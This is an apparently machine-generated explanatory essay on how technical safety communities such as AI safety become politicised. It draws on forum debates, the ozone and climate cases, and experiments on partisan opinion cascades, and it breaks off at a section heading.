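# How technical safety communities become politicised, and whether early norms for political debate help

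## What politicisation means and which communities face it

Politicisation occurs when a technical question, or the community that studies it, becomes an object of political conflict. It is a recurring problem for technical safety communities, meaning people who share research, forums and institutions devoted to reducing the danger from a technology. Physicists formed one around nuclear weapons after 1945, molecular biologists around engineered organisms in the 1970s, and a mixed group of programmers and philosophers around artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2000s. Members usually start with a question that looks technical, such as how a virus might escape or how a learning algorithm might fail. Eventually some of them ask governments to act on the answer, and people who have never read the research gain a stake in it.

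Members often disagree about how to prepare for that moment. On LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI, members have long discouraged one another from discussing politics. They could discuss how people should argue about politics (the meta level), but not the political issues themselves (the object level). In *Against premature abstraction of political issues* (2019), Wei Dai, a long-time member, proposed relaxing this norm. Dai thought it worked badly because people with a strong view on an issue tend to build abstract arguments that happen to favour that view, and readers who cannot see the issue cannot catch the mistake.

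Several members objected. One wanted a place to talk about AI safety "without being implicitly associated with lots of other political content". Another feared that political discussion would attract powerful people who wanted to control it, and thought the site's poor public reputation gave it some protection because people with political agendas had no reason to bother with it. Dai conceded that guilt by association was probably a "dealbreaker" for many people, perhaps including himself, but he did not think the community could avoid politics for long. Existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) is "inherently political", he wrote, and a growing movement would conflict with other people's politics whether or not its members had learned about politics. His main critic replied that they should learn about it in person rather than on a public forum. Dai doubted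 that private conversation would spread the understanding widely enough, and the two did not agree.

### The AI safety community

The people in that thread belonged to a community that was already much larger than the forum. *Whose Safety?* (2026), though otherwise hostile to the AI safety movement, fairly describes this community as researchers in alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluation, control and governance who share a commitment to reducing catastrophic risk and draw on overlapping funding sources.

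AI safety began as a discussion circle. In the 2000s the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might escape their control. Their readers gathered on blogs and, from 2009, on LessWrong. Many also joined effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good and has its own site, the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum). *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), an ethnographic study by Ahmed and colleagues, describes how the field's ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Much of this took place outside universities. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, this let researchers escape some burdens of academic life, but they may also have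 lost some of its strengths.

In the mid-2010s the circle became a field. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 as a landmark. A second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced principles that several thousand AI researchers signed. Universities opened research centres, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of the field to the same period. Safety researchers also went to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and later Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable systems. Some members of the community therefore work for companies that other members want governments to restrain.

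The AI safety community gained influence over policy quickly for a group of its size. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), summarising the work of Ahmed and colleagues, notes that this relatively small group has outsized influence on policy and relies heavily on trust and reputation. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports that over 30,000 people signed it. Campaign groups such as PauseAI now hold street protests, and in the 2026 US elections candidates received money from both supporters and opponents of AI regulation. Some sympathisers are troubled by the order in which this happened. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that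 a technical community sounded the alarm before it had built a broad coalition to turn public anxiety into political action.

The 2023 letter also drew angry criticism from researchers in AI ethics, who work on present harms of AI such as bias and surveillance. They thought the letter directed attention away from those harms and towards speculative ones. The two fields have formed camps even though both want companies to face more scrutiny.

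### Four things the word covers

People who call a subject or a community "politicised" may mean any of four things: the technical question has become a matter for government, the public has divided over it by party, outsiders have come to see the community as belonging to one side, or the community's own members have split into factions and argue badly. One of these can lead to another, but each can also happen without the others.

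In the late 2010s, governments were making policy on AI, but voters had not divided over it along party lines. *Activism by the AI Community* reports that by 2020, AI researchers had contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies, and that the European commissioner Margrethe Vestager had indicated that EU regulation would build on ethics guidelines they had contributed to. Even in late 2024, a participant in *Politics and the EA Forum*, a discussion about election posts, suggested AI as a possible example of an issue that was "still not partisan". This is one person's impression, not polling data, but it is consistent with AI having been on government agendas for years without becoming partisan.

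Pollsters can measure how far the public divides by party. If 70% of one party's supporters and 40% of the other's agree with a statement, the partisan alignment of that statement is 30 percentage points. Bristow and colleagues cite climate change and the Covid-19 pandemic as subjects on which such division damaged the collective response. Voters divide over climate change even though climate scientists largely agree on what is causing the warming. Party divisions with no government involvement are harder to find, because voters usually split over something a government has done or might do. The pandemic comes close in one respect, since American Democrats and Republicans also differed over precautions that no law required.

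People can get a reputation for belonging to one side without doing much to earn it. In the LessWrong thread, one member had stopped mentioning the site to acquaintances because of its political "baggage", which involved no party or government. The member had no particular quarrel with the site's debates or with its members' opinions as a whole, but strangers can find plenty to cherry-pick in a large public archive, and they judge a reader by the worst of it. Scholars have made a more systematic version of the charge, in which the "side" is an ideology and need not be a party. *Whose Safety?* follows Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing the movement to a "second wave" of eugenics through a bundle of seven ideologies that critics call TESCREAL, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Bristow and colleagues record defenders' reply that this conflates distinct ideas,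 and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

Factional argument doesn't need an outside audience. Ben Kuhn, a member of the effective altruism movement, wrote a blog post on why newcomers might find the movement unwelcoming. Despite his efforts as moderator, the comments became so bitter that he began to doubt whether holding the community together was worth the damage. In an open letter urging him not to give up, Evan Gaensbauer wrote that the fight had involved at most five anonymous people and lasted about five days. Even so, a few others had written that they might leave the movement.

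Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the split between the two fields. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them into safety and ethics by keyword, and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one camp, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. The first figure probably overstates the gap, because authors were labelled by the vocabulary of their papers, and writing a paper together makes two people's labels more likely to match. Working apart also doesn't imply a quarrel, since botanists and chemists seldom write papers together either. The evidence of a quarrel comes from the camps' complaints about each other, which Bristow and colleagues collected. AI ethics researchers accuse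 the safety camp of hype, of social uniformity and of taking attention and funding from people whom AI already harms, while safety researchers accuse the ethics camp of answering arguments with pejoratives. Bristow and colleagues insist that both descriptions are stereotypes and that the two groups support many of the same regulations.

Distinguishing these developments makes the LessWrong dispute easier to follow. The objectors mainly worried about the reputation of the forum and, by association, of AI safety. Dai predicted that other people would draw AI safety into their politics however the forum's members behaved. Both could be right, and a rule that protected the forum's reputation would not stop a legislature or a party from taking up AI.

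### Political topics and political ways of arguing

People also confuse two things a community might be trying to avoid. In ordinary speech, politicising a forum means bringing political topics into it. A commenter on Gaensbauer's letter instead uses the word for the "dysfunctional conversational modes traditionally associated with political topics". In this sense any subject can become politicised, even the colour of the sky, which is the commenter's example. One of the commenter's worries had nothing to do with elections. Supporters of rival causes within effective altruism might escalate their rhetoric until simple accusations ("you're a terrible person if you don't support my cause") drove out careful analysis. If that began to happen, the commenter was ready to move debate about which cause matters most off the main channels.

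The two usages lead to different rules. Someone who worries about topics will list them, while someone who worries about bad argument will watch how people behave, whatever they are discussing. This difference arose on the EA Forum in late 2024, when a user posted a case for one US presidential candidate, based on five concerns that effective altruists share, and urged readers to vote accordingly. Moderators took the post off the front page, where it had been gaining votes. The author protested that the post was partisan but not a rant. Others pointed out that long and heated threads about Nonlinear, an organisation involved in a dispute within the community, had stayed on the front page. The moderators were consistent if politicisation is defined by topic, but if it is defined by manner, they had hidden the calmer post. Defenders of the decision also argued that most partisan posts would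 favour the same party, and that effective altruists "have to work with whoever wins".

A list of political topics also goes out of date. One participant in the LessWrong thread observed that astronomy was political in Rome in 1632, when the Church was about to try Galileo, but not in Berkeley in 2019. This participant suggested that "political" means whatever is likely to set off motivated reasoning and coalition-forming among the people present, and doubted that anyone could draw that line in a principled way. The reply was that a forum using this definition would end up avoiding roughly the same subjects as one using a crude rule of thumb, after spending much more time on it. That seems right for a moderator with many posts to review, but it is less reassuring for a community whose own subject may become political.

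### What a norm is

All these proposals concern norms, a word that the participants use for arrangements of very different strength.

The weakest kind of norm is an informal expectation, which members pick up from one another and enforce by disapproval. Its content can change over time. *Mod Notice about Election Discussion*, on LessWrong, says that the forum's norm against politics grew out of an essay and became "a bit more expansive" than the essay. Members may also disagree about whether an expectation exists. The commenter who defined politicisation as bad argument also said that effective altruism had a "strong norm" against discussing government policy. When another member asked whether it did, since organisations in the movement were already advising the British government, the commenter weakened the claim to "some norm".

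A moderation rule is a written rule that someone has the power to apply. Aaron Gertler's *Politics on the EA Forum*, written during an earlier US presidential campaign, set out the rule behind the 2024 dispute. It keeps some posts off the front page without banning them from the rest of the site. These are posts for or against a candidate and posts on policies with only a tenuous connection to the movement's main causes. Posts on policy directly connected to those causes may appear on the front page. Not all written guidance is a rule in this sense. Lizka's *Guide to norms on the Forum* separates "strong" norms that moderators enforce, such as civility and honesty, from "softer" ones, such as avoiding needlessly controversial examples.

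A constitutional rule is written into an organisation's founding document or bylaws, binds the people who run it, and is deliberately hard to change. For example, the statutes of the international Red Cross and Red Crescent movement include a principle of neutrality that forbids taking sides in political controversies. That principle is much harder to change than a forum's moderation rule, which a moderator can reverse in an afternoon. Communities sometimes try to make a norm more formal. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes turning the field's habit of sharing ideas on forums into a formal duty to publish research materials, so that outsiders can check the claims of a close-knit group.

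Whether any of this helps against political conflict depends on four questions that Dai and his critics could not settle by argument alone. Is politicisation inevitable once a technical danger calls for government action, or do some dangers escape party conflict? Do a community's early norms last, and do they still work in a serious dispute? Does restricting the topics a community discusses help, given that its own central topic may become contested? What happened to the physicists, biologists, internet engineers and online communities that faced the same choices before?

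## Why work on technical risk is drawn into politics, and when party conflict does not follow

People who say that a technical danger is bound to become political may mean only that the community working on it will eventually have to ask governments for something, that someone will oppose the request, or that the opposition will follow party lines. Wei Dai's statement that existential risk is inherently political fits all three readings. A community that expects to need governments can still try to keep both parties on its side, but one that regards party conflict as certain might as well choose its allies now.

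### When a community needs governments

A technical safety community needs governments when the people who could remove a danger would lose by acting alone. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that ozone depletion and climate change both pose this problem. A country that cuts its emissions helps everyone but pays for the cuts itself, so each country has a reason to let others go first. A 2026 article in Resources, an environmental policy magazine, similarly argues that without federal rules, no AI company has an incentive to slow down.

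People can sometimes reduce a risk without government action. If a safer product is also cheaper, buyers will choose it for their own reasons, as many now choose solar power over coal. Consumers can also put pressure on companies directly, as Americans did in the 1970s when they boycotted spray cans that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which chemists suspected of destroying ozone. But that boycott led to a US ban on CFC propellants in 1978, and other uses of the chemicals continued, according to Hobson's comparison of ozone and climate change in a newsletter for physicists. For AI, a product that is both safer and cheaper looks less likely. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 blog post, argues that safe AI systems will probably never beat unsafe ones on commercial merit, and that controlling AI will take government action up to the level of international agreements.

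Asking the government to act on a technical risk doesn't always cause party conflict. Pilots report their own mistakes to a confidential system that the US government runs, and neither party campaigns against it. In 1970 the Senate passed major amendments to the Clean Air Act with no votes against, and only one member of the House declined to support them, according to Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*. But few people had yet seen what environmental protection would cost, and Guber describes early support for it as "far wider than it was deep".

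### How a danger becomes a party issue

The usual route from a danger to a party conflict has five steps:

1. Researchers identify a danger and persuade others to take it seriously.
2. Someone proposes a remedy that would cost particular companies, workers or regions money.
3. Those who would pay organise against the remedy, often by disputing the danger as well as the price.
4. The remedy resembles something that one party already wants, such as more regulation, so the other party's activists distrust it.
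5. Party leaders take sides, and voters who know little about the subject follow the leaders they trust.

Climate policy in the United States went through all five. Two scholars foresaw part of the sequence, which is one reason to take it seriously. In 1974, when environmental laws were passing almost unopposed, the sociologist Riley Dunlap and a colleague warned that business would not willingly accept the costs of environmental protection. According to Guber, American conservatives fought the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions, between 1990 and 1997 by attacking both its economic effects and the science behind it. By 2002 consultants were coaching Republican candidates on how to oppose climate policy without offending voters.

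The remedies proposed for climate change were mainly taxes and regulation, which had long divided Americans. Disliking a remedy can also make people doubt the problem, an effect the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay call "solution aversion". This helps explain why a dispute about energy prices grew into one about whether the atmosphere was warming.

The sequence can stop at any point. The remedy may be cheap, or the companies that would pay for it may decide that a rule suits them. The remedy may not resemble either party's programme, or the leaders of the party that would normally object may already have endorsed it.

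### Specialist circles and the party arena

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave a more general account of such changes in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They argued that policy on most issues barely changes for long periods and then shifts abruptly, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. During the stable periods, a small circle of agencies, congressional committees and interest groups describes the issue in technical terms and makes small adjustments to policy. Then a disaster, a scandal, a social movement or a new moral description of the problem attracts wider attention. Presidents, party leaders and the national press take up the issue in what Baumgartner and Jones called the macropolitical arena, where large changes become possible.

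US gun policy is a popular example. In the usual account, officials and experts treated gun control mainly as crime prevention until the late 1970s. At the 1977 convention of the National Rifle Association (NRA) in Cincinnati, members shifted the organisation's focus from hunting, conservation and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. Gun ownership then became a matter of political identity, and state gun laws diverged. Some states now let people carry guns without a permit, while others have expanded background checks and passed "red-flag" laws, which allow courts to take guns from people they judge dangerous.

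This account simplifies the history. Congress had already fought over guns in 1968, when it passed the Gun Control Act after the murders of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy. The issue had therefore moved beyond specialists well before the NRA's convention, and it became tied to a party only later. The first change can happen without the second, because presidents and newspapers can take up an issue on which the parties agree. Even when the parties divide over an issue, they do not divide equally over every part of it. Many Republicans and Democrats, for example, support stopping people under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns.

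### Ozone and climate change

Advocates often pair climate change with ozone depletion because both involve industrial gases that accumulate, alter the atmosphere and endanger later generations. The politics of the two problems turned out very differently. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut the production of CFCs. President Reagan, a Republican who generally disliked regulation, called it "a monumental achievement", and the Senate ratified it unanimously. In July 1997, months before governments agreed on the text of the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries. President Clinton never submitted the protocol for ratification. The parties in Congress then moved apart. By 2013, Guber reports, the average scores that the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group,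 gave Democrats and Republicans for their environmental votes differed by more than 70 points out of 100.

Ozone caused conflict between countries, between companies and governments, and within the US administration, but not between Republicans and Democrats. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, described these disputes in his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005). He said the European Community was the treaty's main opponent and took its position largely from a few chemical companies. His team once came across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. An Indian diplomat told him that this was a rich man's problem and needed a rich man's solution. There was also a late dispute inside the Reagan administration. Benedick had some reason to stress how hard his job had been, but this is a lot of conflict for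 an issue that people remember as consensual.

The most obvious difference between CFCs and climate change is who would pay. CFCs were in refrigerators, foam, electronics and thousands of other products, and Benedick puts the jobs involved worldwide in the hundreds of thousands. But a handful of companies made the chemicals, and a household would hardly notice a new coolant in its refrigerator. Cutting greenhouse gases means replacing power stations, vehicles and heating systems. *To Address AI Risks* puts the cost at many trillions of dollars, though most of that would replace spending on fossil fuels and old equipment. The American workers and regions with most to lose also tend to vote Republican, so the dispute over money was already close to a dispute between parties.

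The companies also behaved differently, though not at first. CFC producers opposed controls for about twelve years. Greenpeace, in a campaign paper hostile to the industry, describes an anti-regulation lobby that found "a natural ally in the Reagan White House" and was still calling the science too uncertain in 1986. Something very similar happened later with climate change. But in August 1986 the producers' American trade association cautiously endorsed mild international controls, according to Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). Energy companies made no similar change at the same stage. MediaWell's *Climate Change Denial Skepticism*, a literature review, traces the production of climate denial to the energy industry, conservative organisations and parts of the Republican Party.

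Sources disagree about why CFC producers shifted. One explanation is that they had substitutes to sell. DuPont, which made roughly half of US CFCs according to MIT Technology Review, identified a replacement coolant in 1976. It patented a way of making the coolant in 1980 and applied for more than 20 further patents around the time of the treaty, Dialogue Earth reports. In 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of a billion-pound market. Grist rejects this explanation for the 1986 announcement, which it attributes entirely to the scientific evidence. Greenpeace adds that DuPont had stopped researching alternatives once Reagan took office because it expected no pressure to use them.

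These accounts are compatible, because the prospect of substitutes made a treaty tolerable, and the treaty then made the substitutes profitable to manufacture. Even with a patent in hand, no company will build a factory for an expensive substitute while the cheap original remains legal. DuPont's testimony to Congress in 1987, that no immediate crisis demanded "unilateral regulation", fits this reading, since an American rule without a treaty would have left European rivals able to keep selling CFCs. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, notes that DuPont and its British competitor ICI helped to shape their governments' negotiating positions. If a community waits for industry to have a finished substitute before asking for a rule, it may therefore be waiting for a product that industry will finish only once the rule exists.

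Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved that CFCs were destroying ozone, although many people believe that politicians acted on a hole everyone could see. British scientists had reported in 1985 that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s, but Benedick says most scientists treated this as an anomaly during the negotiations because it did not fit their models. Thirty years of measurements had shown no meaningful loss over the latitudes where most people live. Proof that CFCs were responsible came in March 1988, six months after the signing. It led governments to tighten the treaty greatly, but it came too late to explain why they signed. Early results from Antarctica may have helped with ratification. By contrast, scientists reached an international consensus on climate change in 1995 and the evidence kept getting stronger, but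 Americans still divided over the issue.

### How the gap over climate grew

American voters were slow to divide over global warming. *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows* (Dunlap, 2008) reported that in 1997 Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to tell the polling company Gallup that its effects had already begun. By 2008 the difference was 35 percentage points. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* gives figures from a March 2026 survey.

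| Statement | Year | Democrats who agree | Republicans who agree | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of global warming have already begun | 1997 | 46% | 47% | 1 |
| | 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 |
| | 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |
| Warming is due more to human activity than to natural changes | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| | 2008 | 73% | 42% | 31 |
| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |

On the question about causes, Democratic agreement rose by 18 points between 2001 and 2026, while Republican agreement fell by 24. Most of this change had happened by the mid-2010s. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found a 54-point gap between the parties on human causes in March 2026 and gaps of at least 46 points in every Pew survey since 2016. Pew's figure is probably lower than Gallup's because Pew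 also lets people answer that they are unsure or that there is no solid evidence of warming.

Even on climate change, the parties don't disagree about everything. Kennedy and Pula found that 54% of Republicans want the United States to take part in international efforts to address it. Among Republicans under 30, 48% think the federal government is doing too little about climate change, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

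The same survey data complicate the comparison with ozone, because they show that older and less expensive environmental problems have also become partisan. The cost of the remedy therefore does not explain everything. Guber's earlier article *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013) found similar party divisions over air pollution and the loss of tropical rainforests. In the 2026 Pew survey, 86% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said that the federal government was doing too little to protect air quality. Part of that gap reflects opinions of President Trump, but it was already 40 points under President Biden. Congress had once voted almost unanimously on air quality. As late as 1990, the House passed another set of Clean Air Act amendments, which also covered ozone depletion, by 401 votes to 25. One cosponsor was Jim Inhofe, who in 2015, as a senator, threw a snowball in the chamber to mock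 concern about global warming.

Ozone depletion may therefore have stayed out of party conflict largely because chemists discovered it early. If they had discovered it in 2007, American politicians might have divided over it no matter how cheap the substitutes were.

### Whether leaders or voters moved first

On climate change, political leaders appear to have taken sides before the public did. Officials in the first Bush administration opposed a climate treaty in 1989, and conservatives campaigned against Kyoto throughout the 1990s, yet in 1997 Gallup found no party gap on whether warming had begun.

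The clearest evidence of voters starting to follow comes from that autumn. On 6 October 1997 President Clinton's administration began a campaign to build support for the Kyoto treaty. *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) compares interviews with 688 American adults just before the campaign and another 725 after it, all asked the same questions. In between, television stories about global warming rose from 12 in three months to 224. Overall opinion hardly changed, with 77% thinking the world was warming before the campaign and 79% after it. But strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it, and the two shifts cancelled out.

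Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested the influence of leaders in a different way. If conservatives get their doubts from politicians and commentators, those who follow the news closely should doubt the most. Tesler found this pattern for climate change but not for evolution, which many conservatives also reject, so closer attention to politics does not simply make conservatives more hostile to science. The timing is consistent with leaders' influence too, because in the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe what scientists said about it. Results from Tesler's survey experiment also suggest that Americans would be less sceptical if more Republicans in Congress accepted that people cause warming.

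Researchers disagree about which leaders made Republican voters sceptical of climate change. The usual account blames Republican politicians and the industry-funded groups that supplied them with arguments. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Democrats did more. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage, and found that scepticism rose and fell with the statements of party leaders, especially Democratic ones. Because correlation doesn't establish cause, they also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, which they present as further evidence of a causal link. In an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, they argue that this is plausible because even conservatives mostly heard about climate change from politicians they disliked, who were urging action.

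Coverage of the 1997 debate supports Merkley and Stecula on one point. Krosnick and colleagues found outright expressions of doubt in only 15% of newspaper stories and 8% of television stories during the campaign, yet strong Republicans still moved away from the administration. A critic of Merkley and Stecula, in the Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*, puts more weight on psychology, because climate change is a dispersed and costly threat of a kind people respond to badly. That may explain why so few people worry about climate change, but it does not explain why the gap between the parties grew, since human psychology was the same in 1997.

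The two accounts have different implications for a technical community. If opponents' denial causes most of the damage, the community should answer it. If endorsement by one party's politicians causes most of it, the community should be wary of its political allies, and a famous champion may lose it more support than he or she brings. The evidence for backlash is good enough to take seriously, but it does not rule out the industry's campaign as a cause, because the campaign could have reached voters indirectly by changing what Republican politicians were willing to say.

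### Countries where the gap is smaller

Climate change does not divide people in the same way everywhere, so the division is not inherent in the issue. Guber cites a comparison of conservative parties which found the Republicans to be an "anomaly". Tesler compared voters across countries and found that the United States was the only one where interest in politics significantly predicted both more doubt about climate change among conservatives and more belief in it among liberals, presumably because political leaders in the other countries disagreed less about it.

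Such agreement can end. Britain's main parties all supported the Climate Change Act of 2008, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. National positions can change too. Over ozone, a Republican administration in the United States pressed for controls and European governments resisted them, so hostility to environmental treaties is not a fixed American trait. The difference between 1987 and 1997 was in which companies stood to lose and which politicians had taken up the cause. Differences between countries are therefore evidence against the claim that the subject alone determines the outcome. They don't show which local conditions matter most, because countries differ in their electoral systems, their media and the size of their coal and oil industries all at the same time.

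### What a few chosen cases can show

Advocates nevertheless draw lessons from such cases. One EA Forum post on keeping AI safety out of party politics looks at issues that, in its author's view, largely avoided it: ozone, nuclear arms control and the safety regulation of aviation, nuclear power and civil engineering. The author recommends describing AI safety as a technical problem, staying neutral towards the AI ethics community, setting up a confidential database of incidents at AI companies, and bringing experts together before political parties take an interest. The author says that language models found and summarised the research, and that the suggestions are tentative.

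The history supports some of the post's argument less well than the author implies. The author credits the ozone agreement partly to "clear, immediate evidence" and to industry cooperation. But governments signed before they had proof, and the industry had resisted for over a decade. Nuclear power is an odd example of calm, because it is Baumgartner and Jones's own leading case of a specialist circle that collapsed, after opponents took their complaints to courts, local hearings and the rest of Congress. Arms control has also divided the parties. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, with only four Republicans in favour. The post's recommendations may still be sensible, and an incident database would be useful in any case, but these examples do not show that the recommendations would prevent party conflict.

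The ozone case shows that costly technical remedies do not always divide the parties. Climate change is equally good evidence that strong science and early bipartisan support do not always prevent party conflict. One clear exception is enough to disprove a claim that something always happens, but these two cases cannot show how often party conflict occurs.

Memory is a poor guide to that frequency, because people forget issues that stay quiet. Suppose that 100 technical dangers come before a government and 20 of them become party issues. An observer who remembers nine in ten of the party issues and one in ten of the others will recall 18 party issues and 8 quiet ones, and will conclude that about 70% of such dangers end in party conflict, when the true share is 20%. Someone who looks for success stories, as the forum author did, will underestimate the share instead. Some issues also stay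 quiet only for a time. A list of quiet issues drawn up in 1990 could reasonably have included clean air, which later became a party issue.

A fairer test would choose the issues before looking at how they turned out. For example, researchers could take every technical danger on which Congress legislated in a given decade and follow the party votes for the next thirty years. They still couldn't tell how much of each outcome was due to the issue and how much to chance, because each issue plays out only once. Researchers can get around that problem by having several separate groups take up the same issues from scratch, as they did in an experiment on early movers, or by comparing issues that are more alike than ozone and climate, such as two vaccines against similar infections.

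## How a new issue becomes attached to a party

Most people form an opinion on a new issue after hearing what others think, so which party ends up supporting it may depend partly on who spoke first. Researchers can test this by asking the same unfamiliar question in several groups that are isolated from one another, and checking whether each party takes the same side in every group.

The method comes from an experiment on pop music that Salganik, Dodds and Watts described in 2006 in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, 14,341 people could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Popular songs became more popular when people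 could see the counts, but different songs succeeded in different worlds. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

A follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed 12,207 people an inverted popularity ranking of songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. This is better evidence that early signals matter, because the researchers set the signal themselves.

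### Ten parallel worlds

*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) applied the same method to politics. The researchers recruited 4,581 Democrats and Republicans for two experiments, one a survey and the other a game. Each experiment randomly assigned participants to one of ten worlds, where they gave their opinions on statements about topics such as robot lawyers, licensed jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies. The researchers had tested the statements beforehand to find ones on which people had few settled opinions and the parties hardly differed.

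In eight of the ten worlds, the colour of a statement's text showed participants which party had so far been more likely to agree with it: blue for Democrats, red for Republicans and purple if they were level. Each answer then updated the tally that set the colour for the next person. In the other two worlds, the text was always purple and participants learned nothing about earlier answers. Participants in all ten worlds were unaware that the others existed.

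The researchers measured the partisan alignment of each statement in each world, with a sign to show which party was more in favour:

alignment = (share of Democrats who agree) − (share of Republicans who agree)

If 60% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans agree, alignment is 0.60 − 0.35 = +0.25. If the shares in another world are 40% and 55%, alignment is −0.15. To measure how far apart the parties are on average, the researchers dropped the sign, because opposite divisions in different worlds would otherwise cancel out. The average size in this example is 0.20.

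### A cascade of ten people

An invented example shows how chance can decide which party ends up supporting a statement. Five Democrats (Dana, Dev, Doug, Diane and Dora) and five Republicans (Rita, Ray, Rob, Ruth and Ron) consider a new statement. In each party, three people privately lean towards it and two are against, so without any influence the alignment would be zero. The screen stays purple until someone from each party has answered, and until then people give their own opinion. Once a colour appears, people agree with the statement if their own party is ahead and disagree if the other party is. Doug and Ruth ignore the colour because they are firmly against the statement.

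The two worlds below contain the same ten people with the same opinions. The only difference is that Dev and Ray answer before Dana and Rita in world B.

| Turn | World A: person and own opinion | Screen | Answer | World B: person and own opinion | Screen | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana, for | purple | agree | Dev, against | purple | disagree |
| 2 | Rita, against | purple | disagree | Ray, for | purple | agree |
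| 3 | Dev, against | blue | agree | Dana, for | red | disagree |
| 4 | Ray, for | blue | disagree | Rita, against | red | agree |
| 5 | Doug, firmly against | blue | disagree | Doug, firmly against | red | disagree |
| 6 | Rob, for | blue | disagree | Rob, for | red | agree |
| 7 | Diane, for | blue | agree | Diane, for | red | disagree |
| 8 | Ruth, firmly against | blue | disagree | Ruth, firmly against | red | disagree |
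| 9 | Dora, for | blue | agree | Dora, for | red | disagree |
| 10 | Ron, for | blue | disagree | Ron, for | red | agree |

In world A, four of the five Democrats and none of the Republicans agree, so alignment is +0.80. In world B it is −0.80. The party division in each world was caused by which two people answered first, but a pollster who arrived after the tenth answer would find a deep division and might attribute it to the values of Democrats and Republicans.

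When Doug refuses to follow his party in world A, Democratic support falls from 100% to 67%. That is still higher than the Republicans' zero, so the next person also sees blue text. As more people answer, changing the colour takes a longer run of dissenters.

Real people are much less obedient than these ten, and their behaviour varies from one moment to the next. This variation can make a cascade less fragile. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) used a standard model of collective behaviour and found that a little randomness in individuals' behaviour can make the group's behaviour more predictable, because the outcome then depends less on exactly who is in the group.

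### What happened in the survey

The survey version had 2,271 participants and 20 statements. Influence on any one answer was modest. When participants could see which party was ahead, 62% of answers fell in line with the person's own party, compared with 51% when they could not. But the small pushes added up. Among people who identified strongly with a party, average alignment was 0.10 without influence and 0.29 with it. Among the rest it rose from 0.08 to 0.21. (These baselines come from the main text of the study. A figure caption gives 0.11 instead of 0.10, which makes no difference to the conclusion that alignment more than doubled.)

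In the two worlds without influence, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement. In the other eight, sets of unrelated opinions became attached to each party. In one world, most Republicans agreed and most Democrats disagreed with statements about great books, obedience and petrol engines, while the reverse was true for robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty. Someone who saw only that world could easily have invented an ideological explanation for the pattern, but it would not have worked in the others. For example, most Democrats agreed with a statement about students' character and Republicans opposed it in one world, but the parties' positions were reversed in four others.

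Macy and colleagues report that on 13 of the 20 statements, the party more in favour in one world was more opposed in another. They also compared every pair of influenced worlds and found that the parties had swapped sides 49% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The parties can swap sides on a given statement in at most 16 of the 28 pairs, so if they had swapped on only 13 statements, the average could not have exceeded 37%. The count of 13 presumably leaves out reversals that were too slight to be statistically significant.

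Even the correlations between opinions differed from one world to another. In one world, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely to think that life would be better in 100 years, while in another they were more likely to think so. On average, the correlations between statements in one world explained only 3% of the variation in those correlations in another.

### How much the first ten people mattered

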